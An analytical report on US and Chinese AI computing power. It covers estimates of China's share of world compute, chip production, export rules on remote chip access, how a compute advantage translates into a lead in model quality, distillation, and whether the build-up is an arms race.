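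The government can't see all of this compute directly. A national monitoring platform covered 857,000 petaflops in December 2025 (高, 2025, *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*), little more than half of the official total. By the time of the annual report, the platform could assign work to only 110,000 petaflops, or 7% of the total. The state therefore can't direct all of China's computing power to one purpose as if it were a single machine.

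A later figure for China, 1,882 exaflops in March 2026, caused some excitement abroad because it was over 6,000 times the combined computing power of the Chinese machines in the TOP500, a ranking of the world's supercomputers. 陳's *南華早報：中國工信部公布最新智能算力數字驚人！高出預估6000多倍* reports that some experts suspected a hidden pool of computing power. The supercomputer scientist Jack Dongarra gave two more ordinary explanations: China no longer submits its best machines to the ranking, and AI figures are usually higher than those for general computing. The TOP500 measures speed on a real problem in 64-bit arithmetic, while the Chinese total appears to add up theoretical peak speeds in 16-bit arithmetic.

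### Why China's share ranges from 5% to 20%

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5%. This counts the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips they own, but not smuggled chips, rented chips or chips from smaller Chinese designers. In ChinaTalk's figures, China's legal imports and Huawei chips make up 6% of a world total of about 20 million H100 equivalents. Adding chips from other Chinese designers brings the share to 7%, smuggled chips to 9%, and chips rented abroad to 14%. ChinaTalk describes the result as about an eighth, or roughly 13%.

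China's share also depends on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same ownership data as Epoch AI but measures capacity in gigawatts, which puts China's share at 11.5% instead of 5%. These figures imply that a gigawatt of Chinese-owned hardware does about 40% as much computation as a gigawatt of other hardware. The comparison of Huawei's Horinger site with Colossus 2 gave the same ratio.

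Epoch AI's 10% share, which is based on customs and production records, counts chips by location and is close to the 9% from ChinaTalk's numbers without rented chips. Customs records may include some smuggled chips. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

The widely quoted 15% figure for China's share comes from an older dataset of individual AI supercomputers. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* uses the same dataset and estimates that it covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity. Because the coverage is so thin, one large machine can change a country's share. The American total in the dataset rose by 24% between June and July 2025, and China's share in the July figures was 18%.

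The Federal Reserve treats the dataset's Chinese numbers as a lower bound because China is secretive about its machines, but the dataset could still overstate China's share of the world's computing power. It contains 359 exaflops for China in July 2025, about 46% of the official Chinese total a month earlier. If it covers nearly half of China's computing power but at most a fifth of the world's, it overstates China's share.

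The highest estimate of China's share comes from CAICT, a Chinese government research institute. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】信通院：截至去年6月中國計算設備算力總規模佔全球約兩成* (2026), CAICT put China at 782 of the world's 3,846 exaflops of AI compute in June 2025, or 20%. Its figure for China nearly matches the government's, so the high share comes from a low world total. If CAICT used 16-bit arithmetic, its world total is about 3.9 million H100e. Stanford HAI's figures imply more than 9 million at that date, which would put China's share at about 8%.

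| China's share | Source | Date of data | Counts chips by | Chips left out | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Epoch AI, chip owners | End of 2025 | Owner, in H100e | Smuggled, rented abroad, smaller Chinese designers | Five leading chip designers, most of the world total |
| About 10% | Epoch AI, chip imports | 2022 to 2026 | Location | Rented abroad, acquired before 2022 | Customs and production records worldwide |
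| About 11% | Europe 2031 | 2026 | Owner, in gigawatts | Same as for the 5% | Same as for the 5% |
| About 13% | ChinaTalk | April 2026 | Access | H200 orders, smallest Chinese designers | All known routes, two of them by simulation |
| About 15% | Tao, citing Epoch AI | 2025 | Location | Machines not publicly identified, chips rented abroad | 10–20% of the world total |
| About 20% | etnet, citing CAICT | June 2025 | Location | Probably rented abroad | National and world totals, with a low world total |

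For most questions about military or economic strength, no single row is enough. A government should count by location to judge what China could still use if other countries cut it off, and by access to judge what Chinese developers can train and run today. The 5% figure is best for comparing what companies own.

### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

The stock of chips reflects past sales, including many that would no longer be legal. New production shows where it is heading. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, with that of 23 million H100s. Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips, each with about 15% of the computing power on average, so its total output would be just under 4% of Nvidia's. The highest share within Epoch AI's ranges is 6%.

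Huawei's new Ascend 950 is weaker than the 910C it replaces. The company shrank each of the chip's two processor dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably because a smaller die is less likely to contain a manufacturing flaw. Half of its 2026 output also uses slower memory, because fast memory is scarce. Those chips are best suited to processing prompts, which takes less memory bandwidth than writing replies.

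Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's when price is taken into account. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT, the version with fast memory, costs about $20,000, half as much as Nvidia's B300. A dollar spent on the B300 buys 3.4 times as much arithmetic as a dollar spent on the 950DT, but the same memory bandwidth. A Chinese company that mainly runs models for users may therefore lose less by buying Huawei's chips than a comparison in H100e suggests, if it can get them.

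Forecasts of Huawei's production have been too low. In 2025 the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, and other estimates went up to 400,000. McGuire doubled the highest estimate to 800,000 for a scenario he considered very aggressive. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make 800,000. This hardly changes McGuire's conclusion, because even in his aggressive scenario Huawei's output is only 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

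Smuggled memory could help Huawei more over the next two years than any improvement in its chip designs. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If it smuggled ten times as much fast memory as China will make that year, its output would rise to about 11% of Nvidia's. This comparison leaves out other chip designers, but Google, Amazon and AMD add far more compute to the American total than Cambricon and Alibaba add to the Chinese total.

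### The rule on rented chips

Even before November 2026, foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed a licence to obtain advanced chips (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). They generally did not need one to buy computing time on chips that someone else owned.

The November rule closes most of this gap. It sets a limit of 12 million units of *total processing performance*, equivalent to about 750 H100s or 300 B200s. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will exceed the limit for a Chinese company. Linked data centres count as one, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), and a data centre that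 already has the chips may need permission if it starts renting them to a Chinese customer.

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that suppliers must ask who the data centre's customers are. If the operator refuses to say, the government presumes that the suppliers knew of the forbidden use. Advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this licence requirement but must report every month. Training a model on behalf of a Chinese company counts as giving that company access to computing power, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

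If the government enforced the rule perfectly and refused every licence, China could lose most of the million H100e that ChinaTalk attributes to remote access, since the largest clusters are far above the limit. Its share by access would fall from 14% towards 9%, but its share by owner or location would not change, so those counts would not show the rule's effect.

In practice the rule will have a smaller effect. A Chinese company could still rent just under the limit from many unconnected data centres, enough to serve users but not to train a large model. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, according to The Vanguard USA, and ByteDance could legitimately need many chips to recommend videos. The rule targets data centres abroad, so it may not cover chips that Chinese companies rent inside the United States. Existing providers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.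 WilmerHale also questions whether the Bureau of Industry and Security has the legal authority to regulate computing as a service, since the bureau had asked Congress for a new law on the subject.

The reporting requirements may be as valuable as the restrictions. If data centres in Southeast Asia have to identify their customers, American officials will be able to replace the weakest number in ChinaTalk's estimate with a count, though the public may never see that count.

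### Conclusions that hold under every estimate

The United States has several times as much AI compute on its territory as China. The ratio is about seven to one in Epoch AI's customs data and about four to one in the supercomputer dataset, which probably overstates China's share.

The American lead is less certain when measured by the compute that each country's companies can use. At the top of ChinaTalk's range, China would have access to 24% of the world total. Chinese companies would have access to more than half if they were renting 9 million H100e, but the contracts reported so far cover far fewer. Most of those chips would also belong to American companies, which the US government could order to stop renting them out.

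China also isn't catching up in total compute. Its official figure reached 2,592 exaflops in September 2026, up 146% in a year, according to IT之家's *工信部：我国已建成 5G 基站 525.4 万座，千兆光网 10G PON 端口达 3340 万个* (2026). It grew about 2.5 times, slightly less than the 2.6 times Epoch AI estimates for the world. Nvidia is expected to produce more computing power in 2026 than the whole world had at the end of 2025, so most of the shares in the table are already out of date. If the official figure is in 16-bit arithmetic, China now has about 2.6 million H100e inside its borders. That is at most 6% of the world total, which must be above 40 million by the end of the year.

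Most of the compute available to Chinese companies comes from chips designed by American companies. Legal imports, smuggled chips and rented ones make up 68% of ChinaTalk's total. They would still make up just over half if each were at its lowest estimate and Chinese designs were at their highest. Decisions in Washington and Beijing can therefore change China's total faster than Huawei's production can. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would provide about 600,000 H100e, or two-thirds of what Huawei will make in 2026. McGuire thinks Nvidia could have sold China three million H200s this year, and he calculates that China could not make that much compute for itself in a single year until 2028 or 2029.

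## How long a lead a computing advantage buys

American developers have many times the computing power of Chinese ones, yet their best models are only about seven months ahead. One reason is that no single American developer can use more than a fraction of the national total. Another is that doubling the computing advantage makes the lead much less than twice as long. Chinese developers also learn a great deal from American models.

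### What a single developer can use

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, or 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute. Anthropic probably had at least a million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, but cloud customers and recommendation systems take up perhaps half of that share. Together, the five companies probably used less than half of the world total.

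ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had access to a total of about 2.8 million H100e in April 2026, including rented and smuggled chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had roughly that much four months earlier. Chinese developers had to share their compute with one another and with the rest of the economy. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants tighter chip controls and action against distillation, projects that at the end of 2026 the top five American developers will have on average ten times as much compute as the top five Chinese ones.

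American computing power is also becoming more concentrated in the leading AI companies. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world total tripled in 2025. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and part of the second, for up to $15 billion a year.

### From a compute ratio to months

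A simple formula converts a compute advantage into time:

lead in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth of effective compute)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and effective compute includes the gains from better algorithms. Suppose the leader has 16 times the follower's compute and effective compute grows fourfold a year in both countries. The follower has four times its starting amount after one year and 16 times after two, which is what the leader had at the start. The lead is therefore two years, and it stays that long as long as the ratio and the growth rate stay the same, because the leader's effective compute is growing too.

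IFP puts the American advantage at about 16-fold, even counting the chips that Chinese developers rent abroad, and expects this alone to produce a lead of about 13 months, according to ChinaTalk. Those two numbers imply that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year:

ln 16 ÷ ln 13 ≈ 2.77 ÷ 2.56 ≈ 1.08 years, or 13 months

IFP reached its 13-month estimate by a different method, which Heffernan (2026) describes in *United States vs China* as an analysis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the index's usual pace of 14 points a year, 13 months is about 15 points. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling of compute would add a little under four points. The formula matches this only because its growth rate of 13 comes from IFP's result, so we can use it to work out what IFP's estimate implies, but not to confirm the estimate.

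A better check is whether effective compute grows that fast. Epoch AI finds that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four to five times a year. Better algorithms would have to multiply that by about three, which is plausible. Other conversions give longer leads. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, which implies that effective compute grows three to ten times a year. The table shows how much the lead depends on the growth rate.

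| Compute ratio | Lead if effective compute grows 4-fold a year | Lead if it grows 8-fold | Lead if it grows 13-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 months | 8 months | 6–7 months |
| 7 | 17 months | 11 months | 9 months |
| 10 | 20 months | 13 months | 11 months |
| 16 | 24 months | 16 months | 13 months |
| 32 | 30 months | 20 months | 16 months |

With 13-fold growth, doubling the ratio adds only about three months to the lead, whether the ratio rises from 4 to 8 or from 16 to 32. Halving China's compute has the same effect. If the November rule on rented chips removed all the million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad, their total would fall from 2.8 million to 1.8 million and the American lead would grow by about two months. Selling China the three million H200s that McGuire thinks Nvidia could have sold in 2026 would shorten the lead by a little over three months. Neither change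 would be immediate, because developers need time to train new models with more or fewer chips.

Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Without any copying, a 12-month lead would need a 13-fold advantage in computing power, which IFP thinks the United States already has. A 24-month lead would need a 169-fold advantage (13 × 13). According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, so even if Chinese developers had only Chinese-made chips, the lead would be about 18 months. Chip controls alone are therefore unlikely to produce a two-year lead, unless progress slows.

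Growth in effective compute could slow, because OpenAI and Anthropic can't outgrow the rest of the industry forever. Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies now hold 20% of the world's compute and their share grows because they expand a third faster than the total, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world makes chips. If effective compute then grew eightfold a year instead of 13-fold, a 16-fold computing advantage would amount to a lead of 16 months, although the models would be no further apart in ability.

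### What China could gain by pooling its chips

The formula works for comparing whole countries only if they use their compute in the same way. China could instead put most of its chips into one project. In the scenario behind AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, China has 15% of the world's advanced chips and begins in 2026 to combine two-thirds of them, or 10% of the world total, in one national project. The leading American company has 15–20% of the world total, so it has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project, even though the United States as a whole has five times as much as China. With 13-fold growth, that gives a lead of two to three months, compared with the AI Futures Project's forecast of three to six.

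More recent estimates of China's compute make the scenario less favourable to China. By ChinaTalk's numbers, chips inside the country, which are the easiest for its government to commandeer, make up about 9% of the world's compute. Two-thirds of that is 6%, so an American company with 15–20% of the world's compute would have 2.5 to 3.3 times as much and a lead of four to six months, still far less than 13 months. Pooling China's chips would increase the leading Chinese project's compute as much as multiplying every Chinese developer's compute by about five.

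It would also be very disruptive. ByteDance and Alibaba would lose chips that they need to serve customers, and engineers would have to get several types of Nvidia and Huawei chip to work together on one model from different provinces. The government's national platform, which could assign work to only 7% of the official total at the end of 2025, is far from able to do this.

### Why the lead is shorter than the formula predicts

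The observed lead of about six and a half months is what a fourfold computing advantage would give, not a 16-fold one. 80,000 Hours likens distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which would reduce a 16-fold advantage to a fourfold one and halve the lead.

The missing lead may be smaller than it seems. In Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang puts the American computing advantage at about sevenfold, which predicts a lead of nine months. If unreleased American models are two months ahead of public ones, as ChinaTalk suggests, the true lead is also nine months, leaving no gap for distillation to explain. A sevenfold ratio is probably too low here, because it compares whole countries rather than their leading developers. But even IFP's own projection of a tenfold average advantage predicts a lead of 11 months, which would leave only two to four months to explain.

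There is good evidence that distillation happens on a large scale. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that in February 2026 Anthropic had attributed more than 16 million exchanges, through over 24,000 accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. About 13 million of them came from MiniMax, which concentrated on programming by AI agents. In September 2026 Anthropic reported over 180 million messages in five months from five Chinese companies, 151 million of them from Alibaba.

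A developer would want those messages because a company that distils a finished model gets worked solutions by asking for them, without the compute it took to find them. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American companies now spend over half their compute on reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the training rewards the attempts that succeed. Most attempts fail, so this uses a great deal of compute.

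How many months this saves is much less certain. IFP based its estimate partly on experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of R1, its reasoning model. In one test, training on 800,000 examples raised a small model's mathematics score from 14.6% to 45.8%. But the small model started far behind R1, and DeepSeek could train it on R1's complete reasoning. A Chinese company improving a model already near the frontier has less to gain from each answer, and American companies try to hide their models' reasoning. ChinaTalk calls the evidence useful but scarce.

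Other estimates of distillation's effect differ widely. Chhabra told Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute that Anthropic's lead of six to nine months would be around 18 without distillation, a difference of nine to 12 months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks a gap of three to six months could almost double without it, a difference of no more than six months. IFP's estimate of 6.5 months falls between the two, but a range of about three to 12 months better reflects what is known.

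The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models' steady lag of a few months behind American ones is a sign of distillation. This is weak evidence, because the formula gives a constant lag whenever the compute ratio and the growth rate are constant, even if nobody copies anything.

The Chinese government and several Chinese companies reject the accusations. When the White House alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand and on distilled data, China's embassy called the claims "entirely unfounded", Heffernan reports. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai attributes the American campaign to unease about China's advances, especially in open-source models. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, published in the investor's newsletter Interconnected, objects to the claim that the whole country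 distils when Anthropic had accused three companies. Its author visited most of China's leading developers. That objection weakened in September, when Anthropic's list grew to five. The message counts come from Anthropic, which decides what looks like distillation, and the public can't check them.

New defences may soon provide a better test of how much distillation matters. Anthropic says its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, at a cost of perhaps 5–7% of its revenue. OpenAI reports that its testers' success in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If distillation shortens the lag by six months and the defences hold, the lag should grow towards a year as new Chinese models come out. Tom's Hardware suggests that it could reach nine months. But Chinese developers are also losing rented chips, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases for that reason.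 The loss of those chips should add no more than about two months by the formula, so a larger increase would be evidence that distillation mattered.

The defences may not hold, however. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and some sell their customers' prompts and answers as training data. A company can hide the reasoning of an AI agent that writes software, but the customer still sees the code and the commands. A Chinese developer can test that code automatically and keep what works. ChinaTalk notes that programming seems to be both where Chinese developers have copied most and where they are closest to the frontier. This fits the distillation theory, though tasks that a computer can mark are also the easiest for developers to improve at without copying.

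### Other ways to catch up

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", which describes how a cyclist saves effort by riding close behind another. A follower knows which methods work and can skip the expensive failures. It can also buy training data after the price has fallen. In ChinaTalk's illustration, a developer that waits a few months might pay a tenth of what the leader paid for the same datasets and practice tasks.

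Published research makes it easier to catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small academic team with limited information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers also released reasoning models soon after OpenAI released the first one. Just knowing that something is possible can persuade a competitor to put serious effort into it.

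Chinese developers share more among themselves than American ones do. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, finds that Chinese developers have mostly published details of their models and that this openness speeds up their work. Moonshot can study what DeepSeek did and build on it, which partly makes up for splitting China's compute among many companies. But American developers can read the same papers and download the same models, so openness closes the gap only if Chinese developers gain more from it.

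China also has excellent researchers. According to Fortune (2026), nearly all the people behind DeepSeek's five main papers had studied or trained in China. About a quarter had studied at American institutions, and most of those returned to China. The number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, though more still arrive than leave. China's shortage of compute makes it harder to keep researchers. Dan Wang lists access to more compute as one reason Chinese researchers go to America.

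The AI Futures Project doubts that talent can make up for compute. In its model, a research workforce 1,000 times larger, with every member as good as the best human researchers, speeds up progress only 25-fold, because the researchers have to wait for chips to run their experiments. The group concludes that two to four times as much talent would help China little. That seems to understate the effect. If the speedup follows a simple power law, doubling the talent would speed up research by about 40% and quadrupling it by about 90%. A stronger argument against relying on talent is that China may not have more of it, because the United States recruits from the whole world.

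Both countries also rely on the same chip suppliers. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware. Chinese companies keep finding new ways to get it. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, so they could train a model on rented servers there and bring it home. In 2026 Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that are meant for games and design and fall just under the export limits.

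Access to American chips helps to explain why Chinese models are good, but it explains little of the difference between 13 months and six and a half. IFP's 16-fold ratio already includes rented compute, so counting those chips again would exaggerate their effect. Only hardware that the ratio leaves out, possibly including the graphics cards, could account for any of that difference.

### DeepSeek and the claim that compute had stopped mattering

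DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and its free chatbot soon reached the top of the app rankings. The company reported a training cost of about $6 million for V3. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's Sputnik moment, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day. Some commentators argued that if a little-known Chinese company could match American models so cheaply, the United States had wasted its money on chips and its export controls had failed.

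The $6 million is roughly what V3's 2.8 million chip-hours would cost at a rent of $2 an hour. It excludes failed experiments, salaries and the cost of buying the chips, so it covered much less than many people assumed. The AI Futures Project cites a later estimate of $1.6 billion as the real cost, though that figure probably covers far more than one model. DeepSeek had also bought many of its chips before the rules tightened, so its success was weak evidence of how the later controls would work.

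DeepSeek's cheap training was also less surprising than it looked. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, a company that achieves the leader's result a year later needs only a third as much compute. A follower can therefore look far more efficient than the leader without having better engineers. DeepSeek's engineers made real improvements, and Chan counts Chinese innovations as one reason for the country's progress. But comparisons with American models released at about the same time suggested that R1 did not perform better for its price.

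R1 did come very close to the frontier on one measure, Arena's ratings. In February 2025 it trailed the best American model by only five points, which means users preferred the American model about 51% of the time. By March 2026 the gap was 39 points. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have never been less than four months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that compute no longer mattered, and so are the complaints of Chinese executives. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had publicly named limited access to advanced chips as their major constraint.

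### Where the rest of the compute advantage goes

Discussing DeepSeek in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim compared compute to factory equipment. A company with one production line can make an excellent product, but it can't make many units or try many designs. American companies used only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so China could match that amount by prioritizing a few projects. Heim expected the American advantage to show in the number of AI systems in use. With ten times the compute, the United States could run about ten times as many "virtual employees".

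The lead in months depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio, while the number of AI systems a country can run depends on the ratio itself. Doubling American compute adds about three months to the lead but doubles the number of AI systems the country can run. Comparing only the best models therefore leaves out most of the chip advantage.

Heim also predicted that China would probably match American models in 2025, but on the Epoch index it did not. He may have underestimated how much compute building models would soon need. A Chinese developer could hope to keep up when reinforcement learning took a twentieth of American companies' compute, but once it took more than half, a shortage of chips affected the quality of models as well as the number of users.

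Events have supported the other half of his argument better. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* pointed out that the company lacked the compute to serve many customers, so the model's low price hardly mattered for the moment. But DeepSeek is a small company and isn't typical of China's internet giants. American companies are also short of chips. Amazon says it won't be able to meet customer demand this year or next.

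Open-weight models are a problem for Heim's view that a shortage of compute limits China's influence abroad, because they can spread without using any Chinese compute. Heffernan reports that Chinese models have often ranked highest by volume on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. When an American company runs Qwen on American servers, China gains a user, but the chips and the computing stay in the United States.

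The number of virtual employees also depends on how much compute each one needs. If a Chinese model used a quarter as much compute as an American one for the same task, a 16-fold American advantage in chips would become a fourfold advantage in virtual workers. The Chinese model might be good enough for routine office work, but difficult research could still require the better American one.

Heim included AI research among the jobs that these workers could do, so an advantage in deployment could widen the lead in models. The same power law that fits the AI Futures Project's figures implies that 16 times as many AI researchers would make progress about three and a half times as fast, if they were as good as the ones in the project's model. Chinese developers would then need to copy American discoveries much faster than they do now to stay only seven months behind.

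## Whether the build-up amounts to a race

The United States and China are both adding computing power very quickly, but this is a race only if each side builds at least partly because the other does. If each would build just as much without a rival, the two build-ups are separate.

A race in this sense, where each side keeps reacting to the other, needs no winner or end. Anthropic warns in one paper that the word can give "the false impression that there is a finish line", though it also calls the contest for AI leadership largely a race for compute in the same paper. The two remarks are consistent if "race" has this meaning.

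### Richardson's model of an arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist, put this idea into equations between the world wars. In yearly steps, they are:

change in A's arms = k × B's arms − a × A's arms + g

change in B's arms = l × A's arms − b × B's arms + h

The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other. Richardson called a and b fatigue, because the cost of existing weapons discourages a country from buying more. The terms g and h cover motives that don't depend on the size of either arsenal, such as old grievances. There is a race only if k and l are both above zero. If only k is, A is reacting to a country that isn't reacting to it.

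Unlike a missile, which only costs money, a data centre has paying customers whose payments can finance another data centre. Fatigue can then be negative, so that a country's compute grows by itself.

Suppose A starts with 100 units of compute and B with 20. In the first case, each builds only in response to the other. A adds 2.5 units a year for each unit B has, and B adds 0.1 for each unit A has. In the second case, they ignore each other, and each reinvests enough to grow by half each year.

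| | A, rivalry | A, own demand | B, rivalry | B, own demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| After 1 year | 150 | 150 | 30 | 30 |
| After 2 years | 225 | 225 | 45 | 45 |
| After 3 years | 338 | 338 | 68 | 68 |
| After 3 years, if B loses 15 units at the end of year 2 | 300 | 338 | 53 | 45 |

The totals for computing power are identical whether or not two countries are reacting to each other, until something unexpected happens to one of them. For example, when country B loses a third of its computing power, country A builds less if it was reacting to B and carries on as before if it wasn't.

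More data of the same kind would not help. Richardson found that his equations closely matched the growth of the great powers' combined defence budgets before the First World War. But if both sides have the same coefficients, adding the two equations gives:

change in the total = (k − a) × total + g + h

The total's growth rate shows only the difference between k (rivalry) and a (fatigue). Growth of 50% a year fits strong rivalry without fatigue (k = 0.5, a = 0) as well as it fits self-financing growth without rivalry (k = 0, a = −0.5).

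Other evidence can separate the two cases. One sign of a race is that a country changes its plans soon after surprising news about its rival, though a new invention may make both speed up at once. The reasons decision-makers give can also help, especially those given in private, where they have less to gain from making their reasons sound good. Spending that customers would never repay also suggests rivalry, but the rival need not be a foreign country.

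### What drives the American build-up

Most American spending on AI would probably go ahead even if China had no AI industry. The $650 billion that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet planned to spend in 2026 comes largely from their existing businesses, such as advertising, and Amazon still can't meet its customers' demand. The Pentagon requested about $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That is under 0.3% of the four companies' plans for 2026, although the Pentagon figure probably leaves out secret programmes.

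The companies are racing one another. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), Kyle Chan said that American developers are spending enormous sums on compute because they are rushing to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any mental task a person can. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar view, that the real race to AGI is mostly between companies based in the United States. This makes the commercial test hard to apply, because if OpenAI builds more than its customers will pay for, the reason may be fear of Google rather than of China.

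DeepSeek's success in January 2025 offers a rough test of whether the build-up is an arms race. In an arms race, a country that learns its rival is stronger than expected should order more weapons. Nvidia's share price instead fell sharply, because investors thought American companies would need fewer chips. The companies went on to buy more, but growing demand at home explains that at least as well as fear of DeepSeek does.

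American officials describe the contest as a race. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has said the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", and the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance. R. David Edelman, a White House technology official under President Obama, told Brookings that in the United States the race is largely a justification for policies with other motives. One episode fits his view well. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on the day DeepSeek released its R1 model, so R1 can hardly have been the reason. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, nevertheless said afterwards that R1 showed Trump had been right.

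There is better evidence that China drives some other American policies. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation they had with President Biden's senior aides came back to China, and that the aides had calculated every move to keep it from getting ahead. The conversations were private, and the administration's export controls are consistent with that aim. The US government is therefore reacting to China, even if the companies that pay for most of the data centres are mainly reacting to their customers and each other.

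### China's aims and its response to export controls

China's published plans do not describe a race to AGI. Transformer reports that the "AI+" initiative, China's main national plan for AI, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It is modelled on the "Internet+" plan of 2015 and aims to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and help the country cope with its changing population. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also made no concerted attempt to pool the country's chips, which a state-led rush to AGI would require.

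Chan also thinks Beijing cares more about spreading AI than about building AGI, and describes China as running several races at once, in efficiency, adoption and robotics. Robotics is a key target of a new $138 billion national venture fund. That is about a fifth of what the four American companies planned to spend in a single year.

Public plans are weak evidence about secret ones, and a country can compete hard without mentioning AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. China's 2017 AI plan set the goal of becoming a world leader by 2030, which requires watching competitors. Edelman doubts that rivalry motivates most American policy, but thinks the idea of a race is more deeply rooted in Chinese policy.

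The clearest Chinese response to the United States is in chipmaking. Chan says two sets of American measures pushed it "into high gear". The first Trump administration stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips and kept ASML's best machines out of China, and the Biden administration followed with the export controls of 2022 and 2023. China now wants to make almost everything the industry needs, from lithography machines to chemicals and design software. Chan compares this effort to the Manhattan Project.

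Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls. China founded its largest chipmaker, SMIC, in 2000 and set out in 2014 to lead every major part of the industry by 2030. In Richardson's terms, China already had its own motives, and American policy added a reaction. The size of that reaction is uncertain. Chinese chip designers have won a larger share of their home market, but they would have done so without any extra effort, because the controls removed much of their competition. Edelman suspects that the controls also strengthened economic nationalists in Beijing, but admits that we may never know.

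China was reacting here to American restrictions, not to the number of American data centres. Building fewer data centres in the United States would therefore do little to slow China's chip programme. Selling China more chips might weaken the case for the programme, but Beijing has held back imports of the H200, which suggests that the effect would be limited because its leaders now want independence for its own sake.

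Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States could provoke it into doing so. There is a little evidence that American rhetoric already has some effect. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

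### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961 many Americans feared that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October. That December the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) predicted that the Soviet Union would have up to ten missiles ready by mid-1959 at the latest. It predicted 100 about a year after the first ten, and 500 within two or three years of them.

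These were estimates of what Soviet industry could produce. The next year's estimate, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, warned in a footnote that analysts had chosen the figures of 100 and 500 missiles arbitrarily to measure capacity, not to forecast how many the Soviet Union would have.

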